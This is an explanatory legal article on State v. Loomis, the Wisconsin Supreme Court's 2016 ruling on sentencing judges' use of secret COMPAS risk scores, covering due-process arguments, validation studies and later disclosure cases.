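# State v. Loomis: the Wisconsin ruling on secret COMPAS risk scores at sentencing

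## Eric Loomis's sentence and the COMPAS score

*State v. Loomis* is a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision on whether a judge may consider a risk score from a secret commercial formula at sentencing. On 13 July 2016 the court unanimously upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that scores an offender's risk of reoffending and lists treatment needs. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion for the court, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), held that judges may consider such scores only within limits and with written warnings in front of them. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2017.

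### The charges and the plea

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, on 11 February 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car while an acquaintance fired from it. They charged him with five offences: recklessly endangering safety in the first degree, attempting to flee a traffic officer, operating a motor vehicle without the owner's consent, possessing a firearm as a felon, and possessing a short-barrelled shotgun or rifle. They charged him with all five "as a repeater", which exposes a person with earlier convictions to a longer sentence.

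Loomis denied any part in the shooting. In his account, given by his lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, the two men had gone out for food and returned to Loomis's apartment. The acquaintance left, came back about fifteen minutes later and asked for a ride. On that trip the police tried to stop the car, and the men briefly fled. Rosenberg added that DNA testing of the gun had excluded Loomis, that the police found no gunpowder residue on him, and that a shotgun cartridge on the passenger seat suggested the gunman had been alone and had fired from the driver's seat.

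On 24 May 2013 Loomis gave up his right to a trial under a plea agreement, in which a defendant accepts conviction on some charges and the prosecutors drop others. He pleaded guilty to fleeing the officer and to operating the car without consent, both among the less serious charges. The state's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016) records the plea on the car charge as "no contest", which accepts conviction without admitting guilt. The other three became read-in charges, which meant that the prosecutors dismissed them and promised not to bring them again, but the judge could still consider the alleged conduct when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the two offences of conviction.

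Loomis later objected that the trial judge, Scott Horne of the La Crosse County circuit court, had assumed the read-in charges were true merely because the plea agreement let him consider them at sentencing. Horne answered that he had compared the two accounts of the night and found the state's more consistent with the facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had applied the right standard.

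### How COMPAS produces a score

After the plea, Horne ordered a presentence investigation report (PSI), which gives a Wisconsin judge background on a convicted person before sentencing. A corrections agent completed it in July 2013 and attached a COMPAS assessment.

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998. The assessor draws on the offender's criminal file and an interview; the core version has 137 items, according to Schimel and Remington. The report has two parts. The risk part is a chart of three bars, each scored from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk (missing court or committing a new crime while awaiting trial), general recidivism and violent recidivism. Recidivism means committing a further offence, which researchers usually measure by a new arrest within a set period. The needs part covers matters such as employment, housing and substance abuse, and helps staff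 choose programmes for the person. Loomis's complaint concerned the three risk bars, all of which put him at high risk. He never objected to a judge's use of the needs part.

Each bar shows how a person ranks against a reference group, not a probability. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the edition current when Loomis was awaiting sentence, the software combines a person's answers into a raw score, ranks that score against those of the reference group, called the norm group, and reports the tenth of the group into which it falls. Someone with a 4 has a higher raw score than 30% of the group and a lower one than 60%. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe printed its cut-off points for a composite group of 7,381 people. Their raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87, and anything above about 0.2 fell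 in the high band.

An 8 therefore means that a person's raw score is higher than those of roughly 70% of the reference group. It does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime, and the same raw score could rank differently against another group. Northpointe acknowledged that if the group consisted of very violent offenders, a low rank on the violence bar would not show a low risk of violence. Agencies can choose among several reference groups, and the default is a mixed group of the offender's own sex. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft Wisconsin corrections report on assessments from July 2012 to August 2013, states that the state had until then used Northpointe's composite group. Loomis's score was very probably based on that group too.

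### What Northpointe discloses and what it keeps secret

The guide is fairly open about the kinds of information that go in. The general recidivism scale draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. For the pretrial scale Northpointe lists factors that earlier research had linked to pretrial failure, among them pending charges, unstable housing and unemployment, and reports that it chose candidate items on that basis. It goes furthest with the violence scale, for which it prints the form of the equation:

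violent recidivism score = −(w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × vocational and educational problems) + (w × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight, which sets how much the item counts. Northpointe based the weights on how strongly each item was associated with later violent offences in its own study data. The terms for age and age at first arrest have minus signs because a lower age in either raises the score.

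Age can outweigh a violent record in the violent recidivism score. Northpointe's guide gives the example of a man of 51, first arrested at 33, with several past arrests for assault and other violent offences. His history of violence puts him in the top tenth of the reference group, yet his score is only 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8. The scale also leaves out the current offence, because Northpointe found that it added nothing to the prediction of violence in general. Whatever happened in La Crosse on 11 February 2013 should therefore not have raised Loomis's score on the violence bar.

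Northpointe withholds the weights as a trade secret. Maurice Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, also found that the 2015 edition of the guide gives the five-part sum for violence but does not explain how Northpointe calculates the weights or the other risk scores. A defendant can look up the published cut-off points and check the answers on his own form, but without the weights he cannot recompute his score or find out which answer raised it most.

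### Why Wisconsin had the tool

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide assessment tool in 2012. Until then, different parts of the state had used different instruments. Bradley traces the choice to a wider movement for "evidence-based" practice, which in Wisconsin went back to 2004, when a Supreme Court advisory committee set up a group to look for policies that would improve public safety and reduce imprisonment. Decisions such as whether to require treatment and how long to supervise someone had often rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's habit, and supporters wanted to use tested data to make them.

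The department intended COMPAS to help it decide where to place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. In Loomis's PSI, it cautioned that staff should use the assessment to identify people for interventions and to find changeable risk factors that conditions of supervision could address. It added that the purpose of the scores was not to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

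At a later hearing in the case, Horne remarked that judges consistently received training in using COMPAS to decide between prison and supervision in the community. Rosenberg quoted the remark as proof that courts were misusing the tool. The remark also makes Horne's conduct easier to understand, since he was following his training, even though it differed from the caution in the file.

### The sentence

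At the sentencing hearing on 12 August 2013, the prosecutor pointed to the three high bars as factors in sentencing. Horne then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, which is served under supervision in the community instead of in prison. His reasons were the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on earlier supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", which suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Rosenberg noted that COMPAS was the only such tool in the case.

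Horne gave other reasons, which Schimel and Remington collected from the transcript. He acknowledged that Loomis had grown up in chaotic circumstances but thought Loomis had made no honest effort to overcome them. He cited a nearly continuous history of serious offences, patchy employment and a need for treatment, and found that Loomis had not taken responsibility for his role in a shooting that could have killed someone.

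Horne sentenced Loomis to four years for fleeing the officer, with two years' confinement and two years' extended supervision, the period of supervision in the community that follows release from a Wisconsin prison. He imposed seven years for operating the car without consent, with four years' confinement and three years' extended supervision. The terms are consecutive and total six years' confinement and five years' extended supervision. The plea form listed a maximum of seventeen years and six months for the two charges. Accounts that describe Loomis's sentence as the maximum do not match these figures, which Bradley gives in a footnote. Schimel and Remington put the total at sixteen and a half years, but Horne also sentenced Loomis in a separate case at the same hearing, which probably explains the difference.

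### The post-conviction hearing

In June 2014 Loomis filed a motion for post-conviction relief, a request that the trial court correct a conviction or sentence it has entered. He asked for a new sentencing hearing and argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty. On 6 January 2015 Horne heard evidence on this claim from a single witness, David Thompson, a forensic psychologist called by the defence.

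Thompson's main point was that COMPAS had been built for corrections departments, which needed to sort large numbers of people into risk categories so that they could budget and assign people to programmes. He thought the tool was fine for that purpose, but said that a judge who used it to decide whether to imprison one person ran a "tremendous risk of over estimating an individual's risk". The judge did not know how COMPAS compared that person's history with the reference population, or even whether the population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. As an analogy, Thompson said that if 95% of defendants who went to trial were found guilty, nobody would think it right to use that figure to convict the next defendant without a trial.

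Thompson testified that the recidivism bars depended on only three things: age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Schimel and Remington called this incorrect, and Northpointe's guide supports them, since the violence scale includes vocational and educational problems and the general scale includes associates and drug use. Thompson also agreed that everything COMPAS measures is relevant to sentencing, and that a judge could use COMPAS to identify treatment needs.

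The evidence about the tool's original purpose is mixed too. The state's lawyers quoted a 2009 article in which COMPAS developer Tim Brennan and his colleagues listed sentencing decisions among the areas the software covers. But Chiodo recounts that Brennan told the news organisation ProPublica, which published an analysis of racial bias in COMPAS in 2016, that he had "wanted to stay away from the courts".

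Horne denied the motion. He said he had used COMPAS to corroborate conclusions he had already reached, and that "the sentence would have been exactly the same" if nobody had attached it to the PSI. Rosenberg replied that a judge's assurance after the fact cannot settle what the judge relied on at the time, citing a 2013 Wisconsin decision, *State v. Travis*. The state conceded before the Supreme Court that Horne had relied on the score, but maintained that it was one proper factor among several.

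The COMPAS score could also hardly serve as independent corroboration, because it was built largely from a record that Horne had already counted against Loomis directly. The 21 questions and answers listed in Loomis's COMPAS report included twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole (early release from prison under supervision). However, this overlap also makes it more believable that Horne would have reached the same sentence without the score.

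### The question for the Supreme Court

Loomis appealed, and on 17 September 2015 the Wisconsin Court of Appeals certified the case, passing it to the state's Supreme Court without deciding it. The Court of Appeals asked whether using a COMPAS risk assessment at sentencing violates due process, either because the tool's secrecy prevents defendants from challenging its scientific validity or because the tool takes gender into account.

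Loomis made three due process claims. He argued that the secrecy of the score's workings prevented him from enforcing his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also argued that a score based on other people's behaviour denied him his right to an individualized sentence. Finally, he argued that a court may not base a sentence on gender, which COMPAS uses in its assessments.

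## The secret formula and the right to accurate information

Loomis argued that due process entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, that this right includes a chance to check the information and respond to it, and that nobody can check a score whose developer keeps its weights secret. If all three premises hold, a judge who considers a COMPAS risk score violates due process even when the score is accurate.

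### Gardner, Skaff and the hidden weights

The right to accurate information was settled law in Wisconsin, and Bradley accepted it without argument. The right to check the information came from two older cases. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that a judge had based partly on material in a presentence report that the lawyers had not seen. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for only some of the justices in the majority, reasoned that the defendant had no opportunity "to deny or explain" the material. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties and held that a trial judge could not flatly refuse to show a defendant his presentence report. The court said that nobody is better placed than the defendant to spot a mistake in the report, and that a serious mistake would probably affect the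 sentence.

In *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Rosenberg (2016) argued for Loomis that a defendant can dispute a statement about his past in an ordinary narrative report, but cannot dispute a COMPAS risk score if he does not know how his answers led to it. Corrections staff could not help him. According to their manual, they had no training in how the questions were weighted and were to consult a supervisor if a court wanted testimony on the subject. Rosenberg also quoted a Texas court that faced a secret test for sex offenders in 2002 and could not tell whether the formula was sound mathematics or "the magic of young Harry Potter's mixing potions".

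Rosenberg wrote that the case was not about COMPAS's reliability or validity, and he accepted that outsiders had tested the tool. He worried that if courts excused secrecy because this tool was supposedly reliable, they would have no ground for excluding a worse one. He therefore did not have to prove that Loomis's score was wrong, which he could hardly have done without knowing the formula's weights. But his argument also left the court free to treat the score as probably sound.

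### The court's answer

Bradley called the comparison with *Gardner* and *Skaff* "imperfect". In those cases the judge had information that the defendant never saw, whereas Loomis and Horne saw the same COMPAS report. Loomis could verify the 21 listed answers about his criminal history. He could also dispute the resulting scores by pointing to other facts that suggested they were too high.

Those 21 answers may not have been all that went into the scores. Northpointe's general recidivism scale also draws on criminal associates and drug involvement, and Bradley claimed only that Loomis could check his answers "to the extent" that the assessment used them. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed at the US Supreme Court in 2017, acknowledges that the record does not settle the point. It adds that Loomis never denied he could obtain the rest.

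A bigger problem arises when every answer is correct but the formula is wrong. Suppose a much simpler tool than COMPAS adds 0.1 for each arrest and 0.1 for each return to custody, and rates anyone above 2.0 as high risk. A man with twelve arrests and five returns scores 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, below the threshold. If a programmer mistakenly enters 0.2 as the weight for returns, his score becomes 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, and he is rated high risk. (If the developer had scored the reference group with the same mistake, the threshold would move too, but people with many returns to custody would still rank too high.) The man reads the report and finds both counts correct. He can tell the judge that he has a job and a stable home, but nothing he says will expose the mistake, and neither the prosecutor nor the judge can see it.

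Bradley's answer deals with errors in the inputs but not in the formula. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the Wisconsin ruling but conceded that a secret scoring method creates the possibility of "a flawed actuarial approach that a defendant cannot effectively counter" with other evidence.

Some accounts overstate the ruling on secrecy. Chan (2024) writes that the court determined that COMPAS was a protected trade secret and refused Loomis access to the algorithm. The opinion records only that Northpointe considers COMPAS a trade secret. Loomis had asked for a new sentencing hearing without the score, and Bradley did not decide whether a court could order Northpointe to hand over the weights.

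### The accuracy evidence before the court

Outside testing offers some protection against a bad formula. Wrong weights should make scores less predictive across thousands of people, and a validation study can detect this without access to the formula by comparing scores with later outcomes. Bradley therefore turned to the studies, but said the court could not judge their scientific reliability.

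The most favourable evaluation came from New York, where Sharon Lansing of the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services concluded in 2012 that the recidivism scale had "achieved satisfactory predictive accuracy". Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined Bradley's opinion but also wrote separately, gave its accuracy as 71%. The state's lawyers cited a National Center for State Courts primer that called the tool's predictive validity moderate, with results between .50 and .73.

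These numbers are very probably values of the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure for risk tools. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives .50 and perfect ranking gives 1. If so, New York's 71% does not mean that 71% of predictions were right. The primer also reported retest reliability of .70 to 1.0, but that measures whether the same person gets a similar score twice, which can be true of a tool that predicts badly.

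In 2007 Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden reviewed COMPAS for California's corrections department. They found no sound evidence that different assessors would rate the same person consistently, that the tool measured the needs it claimed to measure, or that it predicted recidivism among the state's prisoners, and they could not recommend using it for individuals. In the department's own 2010 validation study, David Farabee and colleagues found COMPAS reliable. They reported a value of .70 for general recidivism, which Bradley described as the conventional standard, and a lower value for the violence scale.

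The studies suggest that COMPAS is moderately good at ranking people by their risk of any new offence, but the evidence is weaker for violent offences. None of the studies covered Wisconsin, which had not completed its own validation study. Bradley therefore required future PSIs to warn judges about the formula's secrecy and the lack of a Wisconsin study. A warning lets a judge give the score less weight, but it does not help a defendant find a mistake in it.

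The justices did not understand the tool well. According to Abrahamson, they repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers at oral argument how COMPAS worked, and "[f]ew answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving reasons. Abrahamson dissented from the refusal, which she called a mistake because the court could have taken Northpointe's financial interest into account when weighing the brief.

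### Whether secrecy buys accuracy

Abrahamson cited evidence that COMPAS's hidden formula predicts no better than a public one, which makes its secrecy harder to defend. In a 2014 study of parole in California, Sheldon Zhang and colleagues found that a model with four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS.

Later research supported the same conclusion. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions. They also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well. Northpointe objected that its risk scales used six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had attributed to them. That correction makes COMPAS even more similar to a simple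 public formula.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker. As the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York summarised her argument in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the secrecy is particularly unfair because publicly available algorithms can predict recidivism equally well. The U.S. Department of Justice named Ohio, Indiana and Missouri as states that already had open tools, which let defendants learn exactly which variables count and how much.

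These comparisons show that courts could use a tool about as accurate as COMPAS without the secrecy, which mainly protects Northpointe's business. They do not show that COMPAS is inaccurate or that it misjudged Loomis. The availability of similarly accurate tools also makes the weights more important to the person being scored. Two formulas can be equally accurate over a whole population and still rate the same person differently, so his rating may depend on which one the state bought.

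### The petition to the US Supreme Court

Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court for certiorari, or review of his case, on 5 October 2016. He asked whether relying on a secret risk tool violates due process because the defendant cannot challenge its accuracy and scientific validity. A second part of the question concerned gender and race.

The U.S. Supreme Court's docket (2016) shows more interest in the case than most petitions attract. Wisconsin chose not to respond to the petition, but the Court requested a response on 15 November, and the state filed one in January 2017. On 6 March the Court invited the acting Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, to give the government's views. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General*, posted that day, explains that the Court requests a response in perhaps 2–3% of cases, and that an invitation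 to the Solicitor General is rarer and means at least four justices are interested. Four votes are also enough to grant review, but an interested justice may not vote to grant it.

The government filed its brief on 23 May and advised the Court not to take the case. It argued that the controlling opinion in *Gardner* was Justice Byron White's, which rested on the Eighth Amendment's requirement of reliability in death sentences, not on due process. It also argued that even if *Gardner* applied to prison sentences, the case concerned undisclosed facts about the defendant that had influenced the sentence. Loomis knew the facts about himself, and in the government's view the score had not affected the severity of his sentence.

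The claim about the facts is the stronger of the two, since a weight in a formula is not a fact about Loomis's life. The government distinguished Loomis's case from *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), in which a judge had relied on false assumptions about a man's criminal record. It also noted that federal judges may receive a probation officer's confidential sentencing recommendation if the defendant can see the facts behind it. But a judge who has those facts can decide whether the recommendation makes sense, while no judge could recalculate a COMPAS score to check it. The claim that the score did not affect the sentence is harder to accept, since Wisconsin had conceded that Horne relied on it.

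The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that using a secret tool might raise due process problems if the defendant could not see the factual inputs, if the score formed part of a sentencing "matrix", or if it set a "presumptive" prison term. A matrix is a grid that converts a score and other factors into a sentence, and a presumptive term is one that applies unless the judge finds a reason to depart from it. Either use would give the score a far larger role than supporting a conclusion the judge had reached on other grounds.

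The government's remaining reasons were that the questions had come too early and that Loomis's case was a poor one for settling them. Only one other state supreme court, Indiana's in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), had ruled on risk tools at sentencing, and it had decided under state law. No federal appeals court had considered Loomis's due process questions. Any error was also probably harmless, meaning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Horne had said he would have, and Rosenberg had told the Wisconsin justices that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. A win would therefore probably not have shortened Loomis's sentence.

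The US Supreme Court denied the petition on 26 June 2017, and its docket entry gives no reasons. The denial left the ruling in force in Wisconsin but did not endorse it or the government's arguments. Courts elsewhere remained free to decide the disclosure question differently.

### Disclosure in later cases

The Kansas Court of Appeals had done so three days earlier in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), which concerned a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's guidelines called for probation. The LSI-R rated him high risk, which allowed the judge to place him under community corrections instead of the court's own probation staff. Walls doubted the rating because his record contained only non-violent misdemeanours and he had no drug or alcohol problem. When his lawyer asked for the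 assessment, the judge released only a cover page with scores for general areas.

The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and ordered the trial court to give Walls the complete assessment, with every question, answer and numeric score. It relied separately on a state statute about access to presentence reports and on due process. Kansas law required a moderate or higher score for the placement, so the judge had to rely on the assessment, and Walls could not challenge its accuracy without seeing it.

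*Walls* does not contradict *Loomis*. Loomis had a list of questions and answers, while Walls had been refused even that, which is one of the situations the federal government had described as a possible violation. The Kansas order also covered the score for each item, which Loomis never had and which lets a defendant see which answers raised his total. But the order excluded proprietary material because Walls had not asked for any, and the judges did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits its value as precedent.

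A court in New York issued an order concerning Northpointe's material in *Flores v. Stanford*. People serving life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes they committed as minors brought the case against members of the state parole board in 2018. The board must consider COMPAS scores and explain any decision to deny release that departs from them. The plaintiffs alleged that the tool sometimes counts youth against a person. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had a high score for violence at 26, although he was in prison for a crime he committed at 13.

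On 12 February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to produce the data on its norm group and the regression models behind the general and violent recidivism scales. Regression is the statistical method that produces the weights, so the order covered essentially what Loomis had lacked. Only named lawyers and approved experts could see the material. Northpointe then refused to let the plaintiffs show it to Rudin, their chosen expert. She had said publicly that the company should be put out of business, and Northpointe told the court that giving her access would threaten its "very existence".

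Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy overruled the objection on 28 September 2021. Northpointe's earlier disclosures had confirmed that age affected the scores but did not show by how much, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could not interpret the models without an expert. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the court's confidentiality orders. McCarthy noted that trade secrets have no absolute protection from disclosure. She allowed Rudin to see only paper copies of the material, barred her from copying it or using it in other work, and required her to destroy her notes when the case ended.

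*Flores* shows that a court can examine the formula without publishing it, an option between full secrecy and full disclosure that the Wisconsin court did not explore. But McCarthy was applying the rules on exchanging evidence in a civil lawsuit, and she did not rule that due process requires such access. Even the plaintiffs could not see what their expert saw. The process was also slow. Rudin obtained permission three and a half years after the suit began, whereas Loomis was sentenced less than three months after his plea. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Flores v. Stanford*, records that the parties were in mediation in May 2023 and lists the case as ongoing.

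Courts have been less willing to order the disclosure of software in criminal trials. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examined 24 proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A New Jersey court did order it in *State v. Pickett* (2021), partly because of problems found in a similar program called FST. Experts who examined the FST code found that it left out some of the DNA data, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have discovered this omission from the published method. As in the worked example above, the inputs were correct but the hidden calculation was faulty.

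Cen and colleagues criticise *Loomis* on similar grounds. They argue that a defendant who sees only his own answers and score cannot tell whether something about him produced the result or the tool's reference population was a poor match for his case. Courts tend to require him to show why he needs access, which he cannot do without that access. They suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. With COMPAS, a court could let the defence run the software repeatedly, changing one answer at a time. Loomis could then have learned which answers pushed him into the high band without Northpointe disclosing its weights.

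## How far a judge may use a group prediction

Loomis's second due process argument, which did not depend on secrecy, was that Wisconsin law entitled him to a sentence based on his own charges and character. He argued that even a correct COMPAS score describes how people with similar records behave. Bradley agreed that he had a right to an individualized sentence, which her court had called a "cornerstone" of criminal justice in Wisconsin in *State v. Gallion* (2004).

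### Groups and individuals

Thompson, the defence's expert, had compared COMPAS to car insurance. An insurer can work out which groups of drivers have more accidents and budget for them, but it does not know which driver will crash. Northpointe accepted much the same limit in the 2015 edition of its guide, which states that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level".

Bradley took an example from the Department of Corrections. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if he has never committed a violent offense. History of violence is only one of the five terms in Northpointe's equation.

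Such a score may still be a sound prediction about the group. But Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, checked COMPAS scores against later arrests in Broward County, Florida, and found that only 20% of the people predicted to commit a violent crime went on to do so. A judge could not tell from the score whether a defendant was in that 20%.

Judges generalise from other people too. When Horne concluded from Loomis's record on supervision that Loomis would probably fail again, he was relying on how people with such records usually behave. But a judge can also consider any unusual fact about a defendant, while a formula uses only the items its developer chose. The argument about individualized sentencing therefore depends largely on whether the judge remains free to disagree with the score.

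The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not account for, and Northpointe encouraged them to override it. Bradley expected judges to use the same discretion. A score considered alongside other factors would then give them more information for an individualized sentence. She wrote that due process problems would arise if the score determined the sentence.

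Bradley drew support from *Malenchik v. State*, a 2010 decision in which the Indiana Supreme Court reasoned that risk tools help a judge weigh matters the law already made relevant, such as criminal history and the likely response to probation. The court also held that judges should not treat scores as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or use them to set the total length of a sentence, but could use them to decide "the manner in which a sentence is to be served". Bradley adopted the reasoning and a version of the limit.

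### The permitted uses, the prohibitions and the cautions

Bradley listed three permitted uses and three prohibitions:

| A judge may use a score to help | A judge may not use a score |
|---|---|
| divert a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative | to determine whether an offender goes to prison |
| assess whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community | to determine the severity of the sentence |
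| set the terms of probation and supervision, and responses to violations | as the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective |

The prohibitions came from the department's caution in Loomis's PSI and from guidance by the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation that advises courts. Bradley explained that the four main purposes of a sentence are deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public. COMPAS addresses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. A judge who lengthened a sentence because of a score could therefore punish someone more than they deserved.

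The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any PSI with a COMPAS assessment must list the limitations and give five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
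- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and Wisconsin has not completed a validation study on its own population. Such tools need constant monitoring and new norms as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The rules in the table overlap awkwardly. If a judge decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so a score may inform a decision that it may not "determine". The rules are consistent only if "determine" means to settle the matter alone, in which case a high score can still count in favour of prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the opinion's sophistication but told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would make a person much less likely to avoid incarceration.

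### The two concurring opinions

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but objected to the wording. The Court of Appeals had asked whether judges could rely on COMPAS, and Bradley's opinion sometimes used "rely" and "consider" interchangeably. Roggensack cited a dictionary to distinguish relying on something, which means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, from considering it, which means observing or weighing it. In her view, judges may consider a score with other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

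The distinction is hard to apply after sentencing. The state had conceded that Horne relied on the score, presumably in the looser sense of giving it some weight. Roggensack wrote that Horne had merely mentioned it in passing.

Abrahamson's concurrence would have required trial judges to evaluate, on the record, the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence. This would have given appeal courts more to review. She acknowledged that trial judges had many demands and few resources, but noted that Wisconsin law already required them to explain their sentences. No other justice joined her opinion, so the requirement is not part of the ruling.

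Abrahamson objected to the court's refusal of Northpointe's brief, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get." Her objection raised a related problem, because a trial judge can hardly evaluate a tool that the state's highest court struggled to understand. She pointed out that Bradley cited Northpointe's publications anyway. In 1996 the court had also accepted a brief from the Speaker of the State Assembly, who was defending a disputed law.

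### Loomis and Zilly

Horne had cited the risk tools as one reason for ruling out probation, but Bradley found that he had given the score "little or no weight" and that it had not determined whether Loomis went to prison. She noted that he had discussed the seriousness of the offence, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public, and she accepted his later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The five cautions did not yet exist when Horne sentenced Loomis, but the PSI stated that scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

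That last point is weak, because a judge can know about a limit and still cross it. The other reasons are more persuasive, because Loomis never argued that they were insufficient to support the sentence. They also show how little the rule requires of judges. A Wisconsin defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and will rarely be able to if the judge has also cited a serious offence and a long record.

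In another Wisconsin case, Judge James Babler cited a COMPAS assessment when he rejected a plea deal. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Barron County, and his lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail followed by supervision. According to Angwin and colleagues, COMPAS had rated Zilly high risk for violence and medium risk for general recidivism. At the hearing on 15 February 2013, Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

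Zilly's public defender appealed and called Brennan, the COMPAS developer, as a witness. Brennan's remark about staying away from the courts comes from this testimony. He also said he had gradually softened on the question but disliked the idea of COMPAS being the sole evidence for a decision. Babler then cut the prison term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence in the first place without COMPAS.

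Babler's original sentence would very probably have been unlawful under the rule in *Loomis*, which came three years later, because the score had affected the sentence's severity. But an appeal court could establish that effect only because Babler admitted it. If he had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, Zilly would have been in much the same position as Loomis.

### Green's objection

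Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and found a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

The best reply is that a factor can affect a decision without being enough to decide it alone. If a defendant's offence and record would justify either probation or a year in jail, a low score might lead an undecided judge to choose probation. The other factors independently support that sentence, as Bradley required, but the score has still changed the outcome. Judges can also use scores to set drug testing, electronic monitoring or reporting requirements without letting them affect the choice between prison and probation.

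This reply saves the rule as written, but it also implies that if a low score can tip a close case towards probation, a high score can tip one towards jail. It also fits poorly with how Bradley applied the rule to Loomis, since she emphasised that his sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If judges could lawfully use a score only when it made no difference to the sentence, Green would be right that it had no purpose at sentencing.

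Green also doubts that judges can limit a score's influence as the court expected. He cites experiments in which risk assessments led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight in simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, often without their realising it. If Horne was affected in this way, he could have sincerely believed that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score and still have been wrong.

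The high-risk label also involves a value judgement about how likely a new offence must be before a defendant counts as high risk. A lower threshold catches more people who would reoffend, but also more who would not. *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024) argues that judges who act on COMPAS predictions implicitly leave such choices to the company's software.

### Whether the warnings work

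A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the written cautions would be ineffective for three reasons. The cautions omit the strength of the evidence against COMPAS and the names of the studies, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. Judges also lack the information and expertise to evaluate the tool themselves. Finally, they face pressure to use it, because professional bodies endorse risk assessment, some states require it, and a number that looks scientific can pull a judge's own estimate towards it. The comment recommended excluding secret tools, or restricting them until more studies were available.

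Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's cautions on 878 American laypeople with jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The participants became no better at identifying the people who had reoffended.

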